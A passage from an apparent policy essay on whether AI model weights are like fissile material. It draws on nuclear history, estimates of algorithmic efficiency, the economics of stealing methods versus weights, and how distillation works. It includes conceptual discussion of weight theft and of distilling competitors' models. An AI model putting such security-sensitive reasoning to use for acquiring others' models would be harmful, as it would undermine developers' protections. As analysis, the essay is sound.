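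Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions and later drop them all. The first is that every developer's spending stays constant. In practice the largest companies have increased theirs much faster than others, which lengthens their lead. The second is that everyone shares in better methods, but OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The third is that people can use only the models they train themselves, which is no longer true if weights leak. They write that publishing an advanced model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly, and they advise developers to give access only to responsible researchers. Their model of gradual spread is therefore a poor reason to stop guarding weights, because it assumes that nobody obtains anyone else's.

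### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

How much a delay matters depends on what a government fears. Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that worries about falling behind a rival cares who has the best models at a given time. Export controls can help with that, because training such models takes clusters with up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If it worries instead about a novice engineering smallpox in a garage, it cares about a fixed level of capability, even when better models exist elsewhere, and export controls will not stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement.

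Toner illustrates the second kind of problem by imagining that the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment needed for a small nuclear weapon keep falling. At first, inspectors would only need to watch large stocks and advanced plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not gone this way, but she thinks AI has. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

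That last example mixes the cost of training with the cost of use. The laptop runs a smaller, later model, and its owner still relies on someone with far more computing power to train it and publish the weights. Cheaper training increases the number of organisations that can train a model and give it away, but for people at the bottom of the table above, obtaining the weights remains the only practical way to get the model.

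### Short leads between developers

Among the largest developers, catching up takes much less time. Miles Brundage, one of Sastry's co-authors, judges in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, the main area of competition. He gives this as one reason people become "security doomers", his half-joking name for those who think protecting AI systems from sophisticated state attackers is impossible or not worth the effort. A company with such a short lead can't accept security measures that halve the speed of its research or drive its researchers to a rival. Short leads also seem to make the weights less valuable to steal, because a competitor that takes them saves only the few months it would have needed to catch up.

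In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to governments. They write that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but governments could enforce it to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck and hard to get around. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because its core techniques are well known and adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months.

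The strongest argument that the training recipe matters more than the weights is that a state with the recipe and the chips doesn't need another country's weights and can go on to make better ones. If the danger comes mainly from capable states, keeping any particular set of weights secret is a minor obstacle.

Brundage accepts that ideas leak easily and concludes, for much the same reasons as RAND, that weights are what needs protecting. He adds that algorithmic secrets are valuable only because someone with enough chips can use them to make better weights or get more out of existing ones. Weights are also large files, so a data centre can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves it. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which their owners routinely keep safe while billions of people depend on them.

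He asks for enough security to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, not for perfect security. How much is enough depends on the price of training. When recreating a model would cost a billion dollars, a wealthy thief has a strong motive to steal it, and the defences must be very good. Once the price has fallen to a million, the same thief might as well pay for a training run. A particular model therefore needs guarding from rich rivals until it becomes cheap to recreate.

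A lead of a few months over the next company is a poor guide to how long a small group would take to train the same model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that small groups don't need to train anything, because open-weight models and paid access put the public at most a few months behind the frontier. If so, a leak adds little to what people could soon get legally, which is a serious objection to worrying about any single leak. But this objection depends on other developers continuing to publish weights, and a small group that had only the recipe would still be years away from training the model.

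### What a delay is worth

Most of these writers agree that controls on AI can delay the spread of capabilities, and the defenders of secrecy reply that the delay is worthwhile. Sastry and colleagues write that controls on computing may influence when capabilities become available and to whom, rather than whether they do, and that society will need to use that time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". Even Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and say that the question is then how to use it.

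Toner prefers the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when many people have it. She suggests that before AI models that are good at hacking become widely available, governments could help power companies and other infrastructure operators improve their defences, and software makers could build the new abilities into defensive tools. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Better forecasting and testing make the buffer start earlier, and delaying the release of weights makes it end later. Toner supports both, although she rejects any attempt to prevent the spread of these capabilities indefinitely.

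A leak ends the buffer on the day it happens. In this respect, it can do more damage than a deliberate release of the same model, because a developer that plans a release can first test the model and warn the people who will have to deal with its effects. Thieves may take the weights before anyone outside the company knows what the model can do.

Defenders may also have better models than attackers during this time. In Pilz and colleagues' account, the largest investors stay ahead, so they could use a stronger model to find software flaws before attackers find them with a weaker one. That advantage shrinks if performance at a task reaches a ceiling. For instance, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress has made little practical difference. Some fields may favour the attacker even when the defender's model is better. A very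 capable program for predicting protein structures might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a less capable one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of capabilities that create such dangers.

The value of a delay also depends on whether anyone uses the time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, partly because the work requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction on AI companies needs only an order from the president. They fear that a country relying on restrictions would be badly exposed if a breakthrough suddenly made training cheaper. They also argue that wide access can help defenders. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders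 have made good use of them because they know their own systems better than attackers do. They admit that such transitions have not been painless, and recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Even restrictions that work keep models from people with good uses for them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and recommends putting more effort into reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. That work can begin before a leak and remains useful after one, but it takes time. Toner warns that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

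## Whether material is the bottleneck in nuclear weapons

The comparison with uranium depends on fissile material being the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon. History supports that assumption well for the 1940s, and for small groups even now, but the assumption is much less convincing for states since about 1980.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this down by site, using figures from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

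| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, overheads and heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) attributes about 80% of the project's spending to plants for making fissile material. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and he explains Germany's failure in the same way. German physicists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building an industry to apply it. Wellerstein also suggests that the public remembers Los Alamos better than Oak Ridge because physics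 was the easiest part to declassify, so official accounts focused on it and left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants.

Spending is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Los Alamos was cheap partly because only a few thousand people worked there, but they included some of the best physicists in the world, whom another country could not simply have hired. Material was also unusually expensive. The government paid for three methods of enriching uranium and for plutonium production, while a later programme could choose one method it knew would work. Nearly three-quarters of the project's money went on construction rather than operation, and the plants could keep producing after the war.

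### Designing a bomb from published sources

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of states would follow the first four in getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the experiment from May 1964 to April 1967.

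Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the experiment. Livermore assigned it to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that a small nation could build in small numbers and that would significantly affect its foreign relations. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing and technical help, but no classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would reveal that they were on the right track.

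Livermore expected the experiment to take a year, but it took nearly three, partly because the physicists chose a harder design than necessary. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing scientific problem. Afterward, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima. Fulton's State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, described the outcome as a workable design by three young physicists working part-time.

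Nobody built the bomb. Under the experiment's assumptions, the imaginary country had the factories to build one but could afford to make only one kind of fissile material. An appendix on costs lists plutonium production as the major expense. The facilities would cost about $60 million, and running them would cost $10 million a year, including salaries for several hundred people. The design, by comparison, had taken about three person-years.

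Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its recruits strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not. He was also sceptical of the popular post-war idea that a single secret could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

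In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips said he wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards, because even a below-average physics student could produce a design. His paper is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, since a design that persuades readers may still not work, but he drew the same lesson.

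Three years later the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had compiled the article from public sources and interviews with scientists and government employees. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government conceded that the information was in the public domain, but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later in 1979, after a newspaper had printed similar material. The magazine then published the article, but readers would still have needed fissile material to build a bomb.

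The law behind both episodes treats certain information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone writes it down, even someone who has never seen a secret document. Zhang and Henderson think that if users can extract such information from a model's weights, the weights themselves might be born secret, since a developer can't filter the outputs of a model that people run on their own machines. The law would then treat a weights file as a kind of design document, whereas the comparison with uranium treats it as material.

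### Why early control plans centred on material

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) did not expect secrecy to last, because competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic science. They looked instead for something that every bomb programme would need and few places could supply.

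They settled on uranium. Protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult, they wrote, if people could get it from clay or iron, but the physics ruled that out for the foreseeable future. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both metals seemed to occur only under very special geological conditions, so an authority would have a limited area to watch. In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* likewise described the two metals as having a "unique role" as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel.

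Barnard and colleagues identified three problems in making atomic weapons: getting the raw materials, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. They regarded any activity that solved one of the three as dangerous, including research on atomic explosives. So they saw material as only part of the difficulty, though it accounted for two of the three problems.

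They proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run the plants. They had considered letting nations do this work under inspection, but decided that inspection alone would fail. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as accounts and instruments. Even then, the inspectors would have to judge whether a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose. If the authority alone could legally own uranium mines, the opening of a mine by anyone else would be an unmistakable warning, whatever its stated purpose.

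The committee also estimated how much knowledge alone would help a country build a bomb. In a covering letter, Acheson and his colleagues wrote that the first disclosures the plan required might save as much as a year for a nation that could otherwise build a bomb within five years. They doubted that any nation except Britain or Canada could do it that fast. In a later passage, which one collection reprints under Oppenheimer's name, the consultants wrote that theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time at all, and that the rival would still need a programme lasting many years. They wrote that America's advantage would "depend upon material things" and less and less on keeping others ignorant.

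The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which grew out of the report, and tested its own bomb in 1949 with some help from spies. US intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Leaked designs evidently matter more to a state that can build its own plants, and the committee had probably underestimated how quickly a state could build them.

Governments never set up the international owner that Barnard and colleagues wanted, but later controls still focused on material. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. The NPT of 1968 let its members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of items to sell only under those safeguards, and formed what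 became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. States still decided which sites to declare, and in the 1990s inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up stricter rules, which apply only in states that accept them.

### States that could make their own

The plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues wrote that this would quite probably always be true, "but it is not a law of nature". They expected people to find cheaper and simpler ways of producing fissile material, and foresaw that this could make their plan outdated.

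*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, based this conclusion on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Kemp thinks centrifuges came within reach because ordinary manufacturing improved while the technology needed for the bomb stayed the same.

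*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's article on how much smaller enrichment plants became. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

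This is a problem for anyone who relies on the material being scarce. Muth, who would publish basic weapon designs and guard only the material, writes that uranium does not become meaningfully easier to enrich to weapons grade. If Kemp is right, it has already become meaningfully easier. Locking up existing stocks would still stop thieves and buyers, but not a state that made its own material.

Making the material may nonetheless remain the hardest part. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp call it the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Kemp's later article is compatible with that, since a step can become much easier and still be the hardest one.

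The best-known leak of enrichment technology was a leak of know-how. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and had access to Urenco's secret blueprints and manuals. He then returned to Pakistan and helped it enrich uranium and build its first bomb. The Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons* adds that he later confessed to selling what he knew to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

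Khan took the equivalent of a training recipe rather than weights. Pakistan still had to build and run the plant, but a state with the will and the money to do that could make as much material as it liked, which stealing enriched uranium would not have allowed. The recipe helped Libya less. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the remaining hard part was knowing how to run a research and development programme. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

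### Skill, organisation and motive

Much of the research on such obstacles concerns biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success, because intangible factors also mattered. One is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and working with others and can't fully write down. Another is how well an organisation allows its specialists to share that skill.

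Her conclusion about biological weapons does not transfer directly to nuclear weapons, because she contrasts the two. According to a George Mason University (2024) account of her work, she thinks policy experts underestimate the difficulty of biological weapons because they borrow a framework from nuclear weapons, where the main challenge is getting scarce materials. For biological weapons, the necessary knowledge is the greater barrier. Her work therefore supports the importance of fissile material, but it is also evidence against assuming that every dangerous technology has an equivalent.

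Tacit knowledge matters in nuclear programmes too, as Frank's comments on blueprints and Libya's failure suggest. But a country needs practical skill to run an enrichment plant as well as to build a weapon, and a gift of enriched uranium would remove the need for the first skill.

Many states that could have made the material never built a bomb. Kemp found that most countries with centrifuge programmes, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of weapons and seemed satisfied with having the capability in case they needed it. Robichaud likewise argues that only nine countries have nuclear weapons because the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against them. Alliances, sanctions and a growing sense that respectable countries do without the bomb all influenced that choice. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more about the reasons states seek nuclear weapons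 and to rely less on controlling technology. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, found Kemp's article impressive but doubted that it would settle a question that had divided American experts since 1945.

A delivery of enriched uranium would therefore not have removed the obstacle that was stopping a country like Sweden. It would matter far more to a group that wants a bomb but could not realistically run an enrichment programme. Kemp's argument is about states, and even a plant the size of a cafeteria needs engineers, uranium and somewhere to work undisturbed for a long time. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden looked back on the Livermore experiment and thought that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it had a lot of technical skill and resources. Few groups fit that description, and even fewer could build a weapon if they also had to make the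 material.

### How fast enrichment became cheaper

Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes the same amount of separative work now as in 1945, but much less electricity. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU) and modern centrifuges use about 50, a ratio of 50 to 1. ENEA (2007), the Italian energy agency, gives 2,400–2,500 for diffusion and 50–60 for centrifuges, so the ratio may be nearer 40. At the World Nuclear Association's rates, the 193 SWU needed for a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium would take about 480,000 kilowatt-hours by diffusion and under 10,000 by centrifuge.

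How quickly that happened depends on which date counts as the end of the change. Centrifuges came into use in the 1960s, and a list of plants from the Australian Parliament dates Urenco's large British centrifuge plant to 1976. But diffusion plants were durable and already paid for, and the last one, at Paducah in Kentucky, did not close until 2013. The average rates below assume a fiftyfold fall from 1945.

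| End point | Years | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of centrifuges, about 1965 | 20 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| Urenco's British plant, 1976 | 31 | 12% | 5.5 years |
| Last diffusion plant closes, 2013 | 68 | 6% | 12 years |

Nearly all of the fall came from one change of method, which the averages don't show, and there has been no comparable change since. Lasers may bring another, but the United States spent about $2 billion on one laser process before abandoning it, and centrifuges are still the only process in use. Electricity is also only part of the cost. It made up 70% at Paducah, so a fiftyfold saving on electricity alone would have cut the total there by about two-thirds. Prices also depend on the market. The spot price of an SWU fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in 2016, when there was too much capacity, and had risen to $92 by 2022.

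AI training has become cheaper much faster. The cost of training the image classifier that Pilz and colleagues used as an example halved about every six months, seven times as fast as the quickest rate in the table. The comparison is loose because it sets the whole cost of a single narrow task against the electricity for a general process, but the gap is too large to be a measurement artifact.

People who lacked enriched uranium or trained weights could wait for production to become cheaper. Centrifuges lower the price of each unit of enrichment work, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for training, but both reduce the total bill. A state that couldn't have afforded Oak Ridge in 1945 could afford a centrifuge plant a generation later. This fall in enrichment costs weakens the idea that uranium is a permanent bottleneck and weights only a temporary one. The two cases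 differ mainly in how long the bottleneck lasts and how easily outsiders can see someone getting around it.

Centrifuges made that second task harder for nuclear inspectors. Kemp considers a secret centrifuge programme enormously difficult to detect, whereas nobody could have overlooked Oak Ridge. But if inspectors find an undeclared enrichment plant, they can be almost certain it is for weapons. This is a weaker form of the warning that Barnard and colleagues hoped to get from every unauthorised mine. Possessing chips gives no such warning because they have so many ordinary uses, and a company that rents a few hundred to repeat someone else's training run looks much like any other customer.

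## Whether insight or another model's outputs can replace the compute

Centrifuges made separative work cheaper without reducing the amount needed. AI training has no such fixed requirement. Better methods can reduce the number of operations needed, and a developer can also train a model on an existing model's outputs. Both weaken the premise that the only ways to get good weights are to do the training or copy them.

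### Two meanings of "no shortcut"

In one sense, it is true that insight cannot replace training. With current methods, nobody knows how to get the weights except by running the training, and even an engineer who knows the data, the code and every setting can't write them down without doing the calculation. Yet those inputs, together with the random starting values and the exact order of every operation, determine the weights, so a second run that repeated them all would produce the same file.

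This describes what engineers have managed so far. Nobody has proved that a model of a given ability needs some minimum number of operations, or that no faster procedure could find weights that work as well.

If the claim instead means that better methods will not reduce the amount of training needed, it is false. Researchers agree that better methods have already reduced it, but disagree about how much and who benefits.

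### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers call a method three times as efficient as an older one if it matches the older method's performance with a third of the operations. According to the usual figure, given in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is one and a half halvings a year, so the requirement fell each year by a factor of 2^1.5, or nearly three.

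The figure goes back to a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which compared hundreds of language models and put the total gain over the period at about 22,000-fold. Developers adopted better methods and spent more on training in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions one critic's argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

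Ho tried another approach the following year. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are useful for only a short time, because early models score almost nothing and later ones almost full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

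where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer program then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores.

They related capability to training compute with a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

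Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b how good its methods are. To find k, they used families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences within a family came from compute alone. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models released over the years and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

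e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, the requirement halves in less than five months. Better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because there were only three suitable families, all from Meta and each with four models.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
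|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The full range, from 1 to 50, includes the possibility of no progress, since a factor of 1 means the compute needed stayed the same, but direct experiments rule that out. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

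### What the leading companies have disclosed

Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a closed model took to train, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that these estimates have typically been too high for the company's Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about two and a half times the estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model from 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) concluded that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

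A ceiling of 10^26 can't confirm the sixfold figure, because it isn't a rate of progress, but it suggests that the figure may be too low. If outsiders overestimated training compute by a larger factor each year, methods have been improving faster than their estimates imply. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the estimated yearly rate.

Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different texts and the index combines results from different test settings.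 They show that developers can make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining, but reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the gains aren't due to insight alone.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked at 13 models that OpenAI had tested on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better methods both lower the loss, so here too the curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

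### Gains that depend on scale

The sixfold estimate assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues tested it and found that it doesn't hold for the most important improvement of the period.

They first took a small, modern language model and removed well-known improvements to its design and training, some singly and some together. Most of these improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient. Combined with the change of basic design described below, they made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times, which was too high because the improvements overlap. Even with a generous allowance for untested methods, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

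The researchers then compared two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at several sizes. LSTMs were the leading design for language models before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the training runs of 2023 accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers and some from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many.

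Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They trained small models on combinations of published training methods and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiplied efficiency about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. A threefold gain every year would have multiplied it more than 700-fold. Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy tests, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't show.

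So a group that can afford only small runs has gained much less from new methods than the usual figures imply. Those figures fit a company repeating a frontier-scale run better, because the savings are largest at that scale.

They may also be a fair guide to progress over a single year. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) guesses that AI companies compare the compute used to train each new model with the compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of just over threefold. At the previous year's budget of 10^25, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because the budget only tripled, whereas training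 budgets grew about ten-million-fold over the decade that the 22,000-fold estimate covers.

### The compute behind an insight

Discovering a new method can take surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly a million times as many operations.

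A quarter of the methods took almost no operations to develop, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads a model across machines, used hardware equal to about 50 Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett estimates that researchers could have found about half of the 36 methods with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

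Computers can now do some of the searching for better ways to pretrain language models. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports that a complete automated search used thousands of GPU-hours. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 used over 2.6 million GPU-hours.

These figures are incomplete because published papers seldom count failed experiments, and Barnett did not include later work to check that a method still helps in large models. The compute behind new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests how much compute companies use to find out what works. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers with more compute can test more ideas. Kaplan, who credits better methods with much of the recent progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

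An insight can therefore contain stored work too. A company that learns which of a hundred ideas succeeded can skip the other ninety-nine, but it still has to do a training run.

### Stealing methods and stealing weights

Whether a thief should prefer the methods or the weights depends mostly on how many models the thief intends to train. Suppose a run costs T, and the stolen methods make training g times as efficient. Each run then costs T/g, and n runs save

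n × T × (1 − 1/g)

Stolen weights save T once, if the model is as good as the one the thief would have trained. With g = 3, the methods save two-thirds of T on the first run and more than T in total by the second. The advantage lasts until rivals discover the same methods or someone publishes them. In practice, a developer would probably use the same budget to train a better model, but the result of the comparison is much the same.

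A group that can't afford a training run still can't afford one with better methods. Tripling training efficiency would cut GPT-4's reported cost from $78 million to $26 million, which is still 26 times the budget of a group with $1 million.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft of algorithmic insights (techniques and design know-how) could give an adversary years of progress. They also consider these harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. As a remedy, they emphasise compartmentalisation, where each employee knows only what the job requires. At the strictest of their five security levels, this can involve government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

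James Frank's doubts about how much someone could learn from stolen bomb blueprints apply less well to insights about training AI models, because a rival AI company already employs people who train large models every day. A hint about what works may be enough for them, though novices would get far less from it.

The report treats protecting methods as an addition to protecting weights. A developer first has to secure its weights to the appropriate level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. It may then reasonably choose a lower level of security for the methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

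AI companies treat their methods as valuable secrets. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

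### How distillation works

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of another model's training without its weights or recipe. The existing model is called the teacher and the new one the student.

The developer usually starts with a student that has already been through pretraining. It collects prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as programming problems, and has the teacher answer them. It then discards poor answers, for instance programs that fail their tests. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, changing the weights just as in pretraining. For each token the error is

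error = −ln q(token the teacher wrote)

where q is the probability that the student gave to that token. Over many examples, the student comes to answer as the teacher would.

A developer that can see the teacher's own probabilities, p, can use a more informative error, added up over every possible next token:

error = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

If the teacher model gives "doctor" a probability of 70% and "nurse" 20%, its written answer still contains only one of those words. The student model would need many such answers to learn the proportions, but it can learn them from a single example that includes the probabilities. DeepSeek could use the probabilities when it combined its specialist models into V4, because it owned them all. A customer of a paid service normally sees only the text.

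The teacher can also help with RL by writing tasks for the student, or by marking the student's attempts so that training reinforces the better ones. The student then benefits from the teacher's judgement without copying its answers.

AI companies regularly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

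### Anthropic's account of its competitors

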